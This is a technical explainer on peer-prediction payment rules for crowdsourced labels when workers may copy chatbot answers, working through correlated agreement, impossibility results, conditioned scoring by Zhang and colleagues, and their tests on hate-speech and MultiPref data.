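| Both copy | 96.1% | 50% | 0.46 |
| One guesses, the other works honestly | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always write A | 100% | 100% | 0 |

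If one worker copies the language model and the other is honest, their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If both workers copy the model, their answers match when both samples give its usual answer or both depart from it, which has probability 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.961.

If everyone else is honest, copying lowers a worker's average score by 0.036, from 0.18 to 0.144, and saves her 3 cents' worth of effort. To keep her honest, the requester must pay a bonus of more than 3 / 0.036, or about 83 cents, per unit of score, which is five times the 17 cents that would deter a guesser. Honest workers would then earn an average of 15 cents for a label that takes 3 cents' worth of effort.

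No bonus makes workers earn more when they all do the work than when they all copy. With a bonus of b cents, each worker earns 0.18b − 3 cents a label after the cost of effort if everyone works, and 0.46b if everyone copies. Copying therefore earns more for any positive b, and the gap widens as the bonus rises. At 83 cents, workers earn 12 cents a label if they all work and 38 if they all copy.

It doesn't take a conspiracy of all the workers to tip the balance. If a share q of a worker's possible partners copy, she expects

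- 0.18(1 − q) + 0.144q from working honestly
- 0.144(1 − q) + 0.461q from copying.

Copying scores higher once q exceeds about 10%, and beyond that point a bonus of any size would encourage it. Nobody knows q for comparison labels, but Xu and Malkin found rates of 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for surveys, which lie on either side of this threshold. Even at 8%, the requester would need a bonus of about $3.86 per unit. Honest workers would then earn about 68 cents a label, unless she deducted a fixed amount from everyone's pay.

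These results are averages, and a worker's actual score also depends on luck. Over 100 questions, an honest worker among honest partners expects 18 points and a lone copier 14.4. Shnayder and colleagues suggest averaging the penalty over many pairs of questions to reduce the noise. Even then, an honest worker's total would typically vary by nearly 5 points either way, which is more than the 3.6-point gap between her and the copier. A worker who tried both strategies for an afternoon might well not notice that honesty scores higher on average. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, connect this kind of variability to fairness and to how well participants can learn from their scores.

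### Experiments with people

People don't always find the equilibrium that pays them most, and experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) was the first controlled online experiment on the method. Participants played a game together repeatedly in real time. The researchers inferred each player's strategy from her choices with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for tracking something that can't be observed directly. The players coordinated on answers that carried no information.

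Other experiments found that paying for agreement improved the work. Radanovic and colleagues describe one by Huang and Fu, in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer improved accuracy more than comparison with known answers did. The workers could have earned the bonus by all writing the same number every time, but evidently most didn't.

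Radanovic and colleagues also designed a rule that gives a higher score for matching on a rare label, and tested it on students in an artificial intelligence course. If F(r) is the share of all reports that give label r, a worker who reports r scores 1/F(r) − 1 when she matches her partner and −1 when she doesn't. A worker who always gives the same label again earns zero on average. After each of three quizzes, the students graded one another's answers for bonus points, with the correct solutions in front of them. One group received a flat reward, a second was rewarded by output agreement and a third by the new rule. The groups swapped rules between quizzes. The researchers compared the students' grades with the teaching assistants' grades.

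On the third quiz, students under the new rule made errors in 6.9% of their grades, compared with 10.5% under output agreement and 12.0% with flat pay. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because each group had only 14 to 16 students, the first two quizzes showed no significant differences, and the advantage over flat pay was only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.0497).

Shnayder and colleagues suggest one reason for the conflicting results. In one of the studies where workers stayed honest, the questions had many possible answers, which made it harder for workers to coordinate on the same one without communicating. Workers who share a chatbot can coordinate by copying its answers, however many labels there are.

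Radanovic and colleagues warned that workers could collude profitably if the questions differed in some visible way besides their correct answers. They thought most crowdsourcing tasks were safe from this, but that is no longer a reasonable assumption. In the running example, their rule doubles the scores in the table above, so copiers still earn far more than honest workers.

### Why a better formula would not help

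Shnayder and colleagues recognised that workers might coordinate on something other than the intended judgement, such as the length of an essay or the colour of an image's top-left pixel. They showed that correlated agreement remains safe if the positive entries of the delta matrix have a larger sum for careful judgements than for any alternative signal. In the running example, the sums are 0.18 for careful judgements and 0.46 for copied labels, so the condition fails.

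Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) call a payment rule universal if it uses only the workers' reports and doesn't require the requester to know how their signals are distributed. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, they proved that no universal rule can pay the careful workers more in every case.

Their first theorem states that, for any universal rule, there are situations in which honest reporting does not Pareto dominate every other equilibrium. One equilibrium Pareto dominates another if it leaves every worker at least as well off and at least one better off. To prove the theorem, take two patterns of signals, F and G, which workers would report faithfully in equilibrium if each were the only signal they had. Suppose the rule pays every worker at least as much under F as under G, and pays some worker more. Now suppose the workers' careful judgements follow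 pattern G and their low-effort signals follow pattern F. The requester sees only reports, so she must pay the same for pattern F as if it had come from careful work. The workers therefore do better by reporting the low-effort signal. If no pattern pays better than another in this sense, honest reporting can't dominate anyway.

A requester might reasonably pay more when workers agree on 96% of questions than when they agree on 68%. This rewards good work if the questions are easy and careful people nearly always agree. In the running example, however, the higher payment goes to workers who copy the language model.

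The second theorem adds the cost of effort and reaches a stronger conclusion: for any universal rule, there are situations in which every worker is better off if they all report the cheap signal. Here the proof doesn't even need one pattern to pay more than the other. Let the careful judgements and the cheap signals follow the same pattern, so that worker i earns πᵢ whichever one everybody reports. If careful work costs her cᵢ, then

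πᵢ − cᵢ < πᵢ

and the same is true for every other worker. Nothing in this argument depends on how the requester calculates πᵢ, so it applies equally to rules that nobody has invented yet.

Kong and Schoenebeck had used a similar swap to show that no such rule can always pay honest workers more than workers who consistently write A for B and B for A. Swapping labels this way is fairly harmless, because it takes as much effort as honest reporting and pays no better. In Gao and colleagues' version, workers replace the whole signal with one that takes less effort to obtain, so they have a reason to switch.

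The theorems show only that every universal rule fails in some cases. If careful workers agreed with one another much more than their chatbots did, correlated agreement with a large enough bonus would still favour honest work. That could happen where the workers are experts and the language models they consult give erratic answers. But a requester can't confirm from the reports alone that she is in this position, because agreement would also be high if everyone copied.

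She needs information from a source other than the workers to distinguish the two cases. She could check some labels against trusted answers, as Gao and colleagues recommend, or ask a language model the same questions herself and discount the agreement that its answers explain.

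## Paying only for agreement that the model does not explain

The requester's own model sample, Z, shows her roughly what a copier would submit. She can use it to work out how much of the workers' agreement could have come from copying, and pay only for the rest.

One simple rule, which Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, counts a match only when both workers disagree with Z. In the running example, this rule would pay guessers more than careful workers, because two guessers agree on a label other than Z on 25% of questions and two careful workers on only 19.6%. Two workers who ask the language model and then submit the opposite label would be paid on 94% of questions. The language model is usually right, so most of the labels that go unpaid for agreeing with it are correct.

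A better rule lets workers agree with the model without penalty. It compares how often two workers give the same label to the same question with how often their labels match on different questions that the model answered the same way.

### Paying for what less effort would miss

This idea predates ChatGPT. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Somebody who knows this can also predict what most people will say, so if she is paid for matching them, she should write Florida.

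For their solution, they assume a hierarchy in which workers who have more expertise, or put in more effort, know what workers with less would say. Formally, one way of judging a question ranks above another if anyone who uses it also learns the result of the lower one. In their main example, students grade one another's essays. A student can note an essay's length, look at its writing style and grammar, or judge its quality. Judging quality takes the most effort, and a student who does it also learns about the length and the writing.

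Kong and Schoenebeck pay for each level separately, and only for information that the lower levels don't already contain:

payment = Σₘ αₘ · I(worker's reports; peer's report at level m | peer's reports at lower levels)

The vertical bar means "given", and αₘ is the price that the requester sets for level m. The essay example uses the standard logarithmic version of mutual information. Good essays are usually well written, so a student who checks only length and writing has almost as much information about a peer's reports (0.919 units) as one who also judges quality (0.9305 units). A rule that paid for all of this information at one price would give the lazier student almost 99% of the careful student's pay. Given the peer's reports on length and writing, the careful student has 0.0115 units of information about the peer's quality judgement, 2.8 times the lazier student's 0.0041.

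The amounts left after this subtraction are small, so the requester has to pay a high price per unit. For students whose careful judgement takes 5 units of effort, the lowest prices that work are about 424 per unit of information about quality and 0.56 per unit of information about writing.

When students grade many essays, the requester can apply the rule by comparing only essays that share the same easy-to-spot features, such as having no typos. Two students then earn something for agreeing about which of the typo-free essays are good, but nothing for both praising essays without typos.

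In this scheme, workers report the low-effort signals. Kong and Schoenebeck mention at the end of their paper that machine learning could supply these signals instead. Zhang and colleagues do roughly that, which lets them drop the hierarchy. They have to drop it because a worker who thinks hard about two chatbot answers doesn't learn which one ChatGPT would prefer. But their method depends on how closely the requester's sample resembles what the copiers submit.

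### Conditioned correlated agreement, step by step

Zhang and colleagues call their rule the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism. It works like ordinary correlated agreement, except that all the comparisons stay within one group of questions. The requester takes these steps:

1. She asks a language model the questions and puts those with the same answer into one group. With two possible labels there are two groups, Z = A and Z = B.
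2. For each group k, she estimates how much more often each pair of labels occurs on the same question than it would by chance. The results form the delta tensor, which is a stack of delta matrices, one for each group:

   Δ(a, b, k) = Pr(Rᵢ = a, Rⱼ = b | Z = k) − Pr(Rᵢ = a | Z = k) · Pr(Rⱼ = b | Z = k)

She sets S(a, b, k) = 1 where the entry is positive and 0 elsewhere.
3. She picks a bonus question that worker i answered in group k, then picks at random another worker j who answered it. Worker i gains S for their two labels on that question.
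4. She picks a penalty question that worker j also answered in group k. Worker i loses S for i's label on the bonus question and j's label on the penalty question.
5. She averages the results within each group and then across groups, weighting each group by its share of the questions.

In the running example, the correct label is A on 74% of the questions in the group Z = A, so a careful worker writes A on 64.4% of them. Two careful workers match on 68% of shared questions, as before. But their labels on different questions in the group now match 54.1% of the time instead of 50%, which raises the penalty and lowers their average score from 0.18 to 0.139.

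Copiers lose far more. A copier writes A on 96.1% of the group, so two copiers' labels match 92.5% of the time even on unrelated questions. That cancels nearly all of their agreement on shared questions. The group Z = B is a mirror image, which gives these scores overall:

| Worker and partner | Match on the same question | Match on different questions in the group | Conditioned score | Score without conditioning |
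|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | 68% | 54.1% | 0.139 | 0.18 |
| One copies, the other works honestly | 64.4% | 63.3% | 0.011 | 0.144 |
| Both copy | 96.1% | 92.5% | 0.036 | 0.46 |
| One guesses, the other works honestly | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Both always write A | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Two copiers still score a little above zero because the language model departs from its usual answer 2% of the time. When the requester draws one of these unusual answers, the copiers will probably both have the usual one, and her sample can't explain their agreement.

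The score again measures mutual information, this time within groups:

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σₖ Pr(Z = k) · Σ |Pr(a, b | k) − Pr(a | k) · Pr(b | k)|

The inner sum runs over all pairs of labels. As before, an honest pair's expected score is half this quantity. Kong and Schoenebeck double their score to make up for this. Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor of one half when they state their results, which changes how large an error their main theorem allows but not which strategy scores highest.

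Grouping also uses up data. On a five-point scale, an ordinary delta matrix has 25 entries to estimate, and the tensor has 125.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main result of Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 4.3, covers every strategy, including blends of the two signals. It needs two assumptions about the requester's sample:

- Once Z is known, a worker's copied label gives almost no further information about the truth. The error in this approximation is at most εᵢ for worker i.
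- Once Z and the truth are both known, two workers' copied labels are almost independent. The error here is at most ε.

If there are L possible labels, the errors combine into

ε̂ = (ε + εᵢ + εⱼ) · L² + (εᵢ + εⱼ) · L³

If the requester already knows the correct scoring rule and the honest score is greater than ε̂, honest work scores higher than any naive strategy, and no strategy can beat it by more than ε̂. A naive strategy is one that mixes honest labels with copied or random ones.

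The proof is easiest to follow when the errors are zero. Within a group, a copied label is then unrelated to the truth or to anything the partner might report. A worker who mixes it into her report only adds noise to her own judgement, and by the data-processing inequality that can't raise her score.

The assumptions are demanding. In the running example, εᵢ is only about 0.009 and ε about 0.05, but ε̂ is 0.43. This is larger than the honest score of 0.139, so the theorem doesn't apply. The language model would have to return its usual answer about 99.5% of the time, instead of 98%, for the theorem to apply.

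In this example, however, no pair of workers can beat the 0.139 that honest reporting scores. There are only 16 fixed rules for turning two A-or-B signals into one A-or-B report, so they can all be checked. Two workers can equal 0.139 if both swap A and B throughout. If both write B whenever either of their signals is B, they score 0.080.

Blending can pay in other cases. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example in which the careful judgement is completely reliable for one label and the copied answer is completely reliable for the other, so workers who combine the two agree more than those who report honestly. However, the numbers in the example make a worker's careful judgement and her copied answer depend on each other even when the truth is known, which violates the model's assumptions.

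A simpler example avoids this problem. Suppose careful workers are right 80% of the time, as before, but the requester's sample is useless. The workers' language model answers B on 5% of questions, for reasons unrelated to the truth, and A on the rest. It gives every worker the same answers. Two honest workers score 0.18 and two copiers score 0.095. If both workers write B whenever their own answer or the model's is B, they score 0.195.

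The workers in this example make the full effort, but the requester still doesn't get their judgements. A content screener who flags an answer if either she or her chatbot sees a problem follows this rule. A worker gains from blending only if her partner also blends, since she scores 0.171 if her partner reports honestly.

If the requester worries only about naive strategies, a much weaker assumption is enough. Honest judgements must agree more, within groups, than two copied labels do, and more than a copied label and an honest one do:

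I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) > max( I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ | Z), I(Zᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) )

A worker who answers some questions honestly and copies on the rest gets a weighted average of the scores for honesty and copying, so no mixture can score higher than the best strategy in it. The running example easily meets this condition, with an honest score of 0.139 compared with 0.036 and 0.011.

So far, the requester has known which pairs of labels should count as agreement. With more than two labels, she may have to learn this from the reports, even though some workers may have copied. Zhang and colleagues show that copiers can't gain by distorting what she learns, because whatever 0-or-1 rule she ends up with, no strategy can score more than honest workers would under the correct rule. But they prove this only when ε and εᵢ are exactly zero, which is unlikely with a real language model. They also assume that she would learn the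 correct rule if everyone were honest.

### Why the impossibility proof no longer applies

The impossibility proof of Gao and colleagues relies on low-effort signals in one situation being indistinguishable from careful judgements in another. A requester with her own sample can often tell the two situations apart. In the running example, a copied label matches Z on 96% of questions and a careful one on 64%, so even if copiers agreed with each other as often as careful workers did, their reports would match Z more often. The proof applies only if careful judgements in one situation also have the same relationship to Z as copies in the other.

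Gao and colleagues recommend checking labels against trusted answers, which correlate with the signal the requester wants. Conditioning on Z instead uses a source that correlates with the signal she doesn't want, and this is far cheaper because she needs a language model rather than an expert.

But this works only for low-effort signals that Z reflects. Suppose all workers choose the longer of two chatbot answers, and the requester's language model prefers the longer one 70% of the time. The workers' answers match on every shared question, and on 58% of pairs of different questions within a group. They therefore score 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, three times as much as honest workers.

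She can stop this by grouping the questions by length as well as by Z. Within each group, workers who always choose the longer answer would always give the same label and score zero. But she has to anticipate that workers might use length. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge the same weakness in their own scheme, where workers might coordinate on something as arbitrary as the third letter of the third word.

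### What the requester has to pay

The theorems rank strategies by score and do not account for how much effort each one takes. A worker may prefer a lower-scoring strategy if it saves her enough work, so the requester has to choose a bonus large enough to make the higher score worth the extra effort.

In the running example, if everyone else is honest, a worker who copies loses 0.127 points per label and saves 3 cents. A bonus above 3 / 0.127, or about 24 cents per point, keeps her honest, compared with about 83 cents without conditioning. The requester's bill falls even more, because scores are lower too. Honest workers would earn about 3.3 cents a label instead of 15.

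A worker can't do better by working on only some of the questions. With honest partners, each question she answers carefully adds the same 0.127 points and costs the same 3 cents, so a bonus that makes one careful label worthwhile makes all of them worthwhile.

The difference is also easier to notice. Over 100 questions, an honest worker expects 13.9 points and a lone copier expects 1.1, a gap of 12.8 points. Without conditioning, the gap was only 3.6. In both cases, luck typically moves either total by about 5 points.

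Universal copying is still an equilibrium. If everyone else copies, a worker who labels honestly scores 0.011 instead of 0.036, and the effort costs her the equivalent of 3 cents a label. No bonus, however large, would make it worthwhile for her to be the first to stop copying.

Conditioning changes which equilibrium workers prefer. Without it, copying paid better at every bonus. With it, a bonus of b cents earns each worker 0.139b − 3 cents a label after the cost of effort if they all work, and 0.036b cents if they all copy. Working therefore pays better once b exceeds about 29 cents. At 40 cents, workers earn about 2.5 cents a label after the cost of effort if they all work and 1.4 if they all copy. Between 24 and 29 cents, working is an equilibrium, but workers would be better off if they all copied.

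In a crowd where a share q of possible partners copy, careful work is worthwhile if

b · (0.127 − 0.152q) > 3

If 8% of labellers copy, the rate Xu and Malkin found for surveys on Prolific, a bonus of 26 cents is enough, compared with $3.86 without conditioning. With a bonus of 40 cents, a labeller does better by being honest as long as no more than about a third of the partners copy. A bonus of a dollar raises that limit to 64%. No bonus works above about 84%, the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk. A requester with that many copiers would have to remove some of them before payment could help much.

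### If the workers use a different model

All these figures assume that the requester and the workers use the same language model. If they don't, the result depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Different language models often seem to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer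 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on a newer benchmark of legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. A worker who takes the majority answer from several chatbots may therefore still repeat their shared mistakes.

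These figures don't carry over directly to a choice between A and B, where two wrong answers to a question are always the same. For such choices, we need to know whether the models are wrong on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

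To see what this means for pay, suppose that all the copiers use a second language model, as accurate and as consistent as the requester's. The scores depend on the correlation between the two models' errors:

| Models used by requester and copiers | Both work honestly | One copies, the other works honestly | Both copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| Different models, error correlation 0.77 | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
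| Different models, unrelated errors | 0.139 | 0.111 | 0.434 |

With a correlation of 0.77, a lone copier still scores badly, and a bonus of about 29 cents would deter her. But if everyone copies, workers score more than they would if everyone were honest, so no bonus can make universal honesty better for them than universal copying. The two models in this row have the same opinion on 91% of questions. That figure would need to be about 94% for honest workers to score as much as copiers.

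If the models' errors are unrelated, conditioning raises the bonus needed to deter a lone copier from $0.83 to $1.08. The requester's sample is often right, so it explains part of what honest workers agree on, but it explains little of what copiers agree on. A worker who suspects which language model the requester uses therefore has a reason to copy from an unusual one.

Zhang and colleagues consider copying less of a problem when each copier uses a different language model, because the copied labels then agree less and ordinary quality checks can flag them as outliers. That is partly right, but different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the copied labels can still agree with each other when they are wrong.

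### If people and models like the same things

The analysis also assumes that careful workers and language models make mistakes independently. This assumption would fail if both tended to prefer longer answers, because the requester's sample would then explain part of the agreement between honest workers.

Suppose careful workers are right on 90% of questions where the language model's answer is right, but on only 50% where it is wrong. They are still right 80% of the time overall. Their agreement with one another rises to 74% of questions, but their conditioned score falls from 0.139 to 0.074. The bonus needed to keep a lone worker honest rises from 24 cents to 58, and the bonus needed for workers to earn more when all are honest than when all copy rises from 29 cents to 79.

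The lower score is correct in one sense, because the requester wants whatever the workers' judgements contain that Z lacks, and here they contain less of it. But careful judgement still takes the worker just as much effort. The rule can also treat individuals unfairly. If one worker shares the model's taste and her partners don't, she scores 0.097 despite doing the same work and reporting it honestly, while an equally accurate colleague with independent errors scores 0.139.

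### Taking the lowest score over several models

A requester who doesn't know which language model the workers use can sample several. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each worker's conditioned score for every candidate model and paying her according to the lowest. A copier should score low when the requester conditions on the model she copied, while an honest worker should score reasonably well whichever model is used.

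This fixes the case where the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77. Copiers score 0.170 when the requester conditions on her first model and 0.036 when she conditions on the one they copied, so she pays them based on 0.036. Honest workers score 0.139 with either model.

She could instead condition on all the models at once, by putting two questions in the same group only if each model gave the same answer to both. That would require far more data. With five models and a five-point scale there are 3,125 possible groups, so 10,000 questions would leave an average of about three in each. Taking the lowest score needs only five calculations with five groups each.

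Zhang and colleagues offer the minimum as a practical remedy but give no proof that it works. It fails if the list includes neither the workers' model nor one very like it. It can also fail when the list is complete, because the lowest score for honest workers may come from a different model than the lowest score for copiers. A candidate model whose answers happen to match most of the workers' honest opinions will lower their pay even if nobody copies from it. Adding a model to the list can catch more copiers, but it may also lower an honest worker's score and can never raise it.

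## Tests of conditioned scoring on real label sets

Whether conditioned scoring works in practice depends on how often people agree with one another and with language models. In the final version of their paper, *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement on two existing sets of human labels. They then replaced some workers with simulated cheaters and tested whether the score could identify them.

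### The labels

One set contains 3,459 comments that people posted under political news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in August 2021. For each comment, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether it was hateful, whether it was offensive and whether it was toxic. The average worker judged 73 comments.

How the collectors recruited these workers may have made the test harder. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* that each worker first had to label three trial comments, and passed only if their labels matched those of three existing automatic classifiers. Screening on only three comments may have had little effect, but any effect it had favoured people who agree with software, who are harder to tell from copiers.

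Few of these workers are likely to have copied from a chatbot, because most of the labelling probably took place before ChatGPT was available. The labels existed by April 2023, when Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) compared them with ChatGPT's answers in *"HOT" ChatGPT* and found that they matched about 80% of the time.

The other set, MultiPref, is closer to what AI developers buy. It has 10,461 questions, each showing two language models' answers to the same prompt. Two ordinary workers and two experts rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", with a tie in the middle. The raters all came from Prolific and rated about 180 pairs each on average. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, there were 227 raters, and an expert was someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. About 26% of the ratings were ties.

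MultiPref came out in 2024, so its raters could have used a chatbot, but Zhang and colleagues treat every original label in both sets as careful human work.

### How much agreement one sample explains

Zhang and colleagues used five language models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi, which anyone can download. They left out Llama and Gemini, which refused to answer the questions about toxicity. Each model answered every question three times. Two of its answers served as the labels of two copiers, Zᵢ and Zⱼ, and the third as the requester's sample, Z. They drew two human labels at random to serve as the careful judgements, Xᵢ and Xⱼ.

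The main theorem requires that, once the requester has her sample, a copied label gives almost no further information about the truth or about other copied labels. This condition did not hold in general. Even when all the samples came from the same model, copied labels remained correlated with each other and with human labels.

The size of the failure varies by task. Random answers to the comparison questions have a measured mutual information of about 0.05, because chance differences never cancel exactly in a finite sample. Every pair of copied labels on the comparisons exceeded that figure, most by a wide margin. For hatefulness, 20 of the 25 combinations of models were below 0.05, and the lowest was 0.004, although Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison pattern as holding in all their data. Chance adds less to the measurement with two labels than with five, probably no more than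 0.02 here, so many of the hatefulness figures still show some correlation, though a few are close to zero.

The weaker condition, which protects only against naive strategies, fared much better. It requires honest workers to agree with each other, within groups, more than copiers do. The table gives the mutual information between two human labels, followed by that between two copied labels, when the requester and both copiers use the same model:

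| Model | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.27 / 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| Gemma | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 | 0.28 / 0.25 |
| Mistral | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 0.24 |
| Phi | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.19 / 0.07 | 0.22 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.25 |

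The people score higher in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception, GPT-4 on the comparisons, matters because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models and comparisons are what developers buy for RLHF. If every rater copied GPT-4 and the requester conditioned on GPT-4, the raters would score higher than if they all worked honestly, so no bonus could make universal honesty the better option for them.

One possible reason is that a single sample doesn't fully show how GPT-4 tends to answer. In the running example, the model returns its usual opinion 98% of the time, so one sample is nearly enough. But on a five-point scale, a model's answers may vary between "slightly better" and "clearly better" on one question and stay the same on the next. Two copiers share that tendency, and the requester sees only one sample of it. She could ask the model several times and group questions by the whole set of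 answers, but she would need more data to fill the groups.

The GPT-4 results also show why conditioning is worthwhile. Before conditioning, GPT-4's ratings of the comparisons had more mutual information with human ratings than two experts' ratings had with each other. This can happen because human raters are noisy. In the running example, a language model that was right 85% of the time would match a careful worker on 71% of questions, while a second careful worker would match her on only 68%. Under ordinary correlated agreement, even a lone copier would then score higher than the honest raters. After Zhang and colleagues conditioned on a separate GPT-4 sample, human ratings had significantly more mutual information with each other than GPT-4's ratings had with them.

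This reversal depends on conditioning on the model the copier used. When the copier and the requester used different models, the copied labels were often still much more closely related to human labels than random answers would have been, and honest workers could lose their lead. In the published figures for pairs of copiers, at least one of the two always uses the requester's model. The figures therefore omit the case that should worry the requester most, in which all the copiers share a model that she didn't sample.

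### Finding simulated cheaters

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues took the original workers and replaced the labels of a random selection. They simulated three kinds of cheater:

- Model copiers submitted a language model's answer to every question.
- Random answerers drew each label at random, in proportion to how common it was in the data.
- Majority-label answerers gave the most common label 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

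Model copiers made up 0 to 20% of the crowd. The other two groups each made up a random share in the same range, drawn 50 times for each share of model copiers.

Zhang and colleagues compared the conditioned score with four other scoring methods. The three familiar ones are output agreement, correlated agreement, and the rule that counts a match only when the label differs from the requester's sample.

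The fourth is a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, usually called EM, for expectation–maximization. It begins with a rough estimate of the correct labels and of how often each worker mistakes one label for another. It then uses the error rates to improve the estimated labels, uses those labels to improve the error rates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. A worker's score is her estimated accuracy. The method assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so when several copiers share a mistake, it treats their agreement as strong evidence that they are right.

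The measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means that every honest worker scores higher than every cheater, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, cheaters score higher more often than not.

These are the average results when the copiers and the requester both used GPT-4. The number in brackets is the AUC that the method fell below in the worst tenth of trials.

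| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| Correlated agreement | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.70 (0.43) |
| Agreement that differs from the model | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.70 (0.45) |
| EM | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.41) |
| Conditioned score | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.87) | 0.85 (0.77) |

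The conditioned score leads the best rival by only one or two points on the comments, but by 15 on the comparisons. In the worst tenth of the comparison trials, all four rivals did worse than chance, while the conditioned score stayed useful in nearly every trial.

The large lead on comparisons disappears with the other four models. The next table gives the AUC of the conditioned score, followed by that of whichever rival did best:

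| Copiers' model | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.96 |
| Mistral | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Gemma | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.97 |

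For comparisons, EM equals or beats the conditioned score with every model except GPT-4. This is probably because the weaker models' ratings differ more from people's, so EM can identify the copiers as inaccurate raters. It can't do that with GPT-4, whose ratings resemble a good rater's. A worker copying today would probably use a model much stronger than Phi, so the GPT-4 row is the most relevant to developers now. But model strength can't explain all the results, because on the offensive and toxic questions the conditioned score has its largest leads with the three small models.

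Picking the best rival after the fact also favors the rivals, since a requester doesn't know beforehand which one will suit her crowd. Across all 20 cases, the conditioned score's average AUC never fell below 0.78, while each of the others fell to 0.68 or lower in at least one case. Zhang and colleagues claim that their score is the most reliable across different crowds, not that it performs best in every one.

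EM and correlated agreement both did well when few people copied the model, but got worse as the share of copiers rose towards 20%. EM was also often better when all the cheaters either answered at random or gave the majority label. The rule that counts only disagreement with the model did badly when few people copied it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their remedy of taking each worker's lowest score over several candidate models. Each simulated copier used one of two models, chosen at random, and the requester conditioned on each in turn. Taking the lowest score was again the most reliable method. However, the requester's list contained exactly those two models, so the experiment didn't test a list that omits the model a worker used.

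### How many questions the requester must ask the model

A requester can save money by putting only some of the questions to a language model and scoring workers on those. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 20% to 100% in crowds where 15% of workers copied a model. Detection improved as the share rose. With half the questions, the conditioned score beat ordinary correlated agreement in every case except GPT-3.5 copiers on hatefulness. Where human and machine labels were easy to separate, 20% was sometimes enough.

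Half of the comparison set is about 5,200 questions, a small job for a language model. The number of labels per worker is a tighter limit. If the requester samples half the questions, a rater with 180 comparisons is still scored on about 90, but a worker with 73 comments is scored on only about 36, so chance has a large effect on her score.

### Honest workers with low scores

Even with conditioning, some of the original workers scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been cheating already, or had unusually hard questions. Others may have interpreted the comments differently. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues found that how workers interpreted a comment affected how they labelled it, and someone with an unusual view of what is offensive will agree less with her peers even if she reads carefully.

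An AUC of 0.85 allows many such cases. Suppose that a fifth of 227 raters are cheaters, and that the scores of cheaters and honest raters follow bell curves of the same width. If the requester dismissed everyone who scored below the average cheater, she would dismiss about 23 of the 45 cheaters and about 13 of the 182 honest raters, so more than a third of the people dismissed would be honest.

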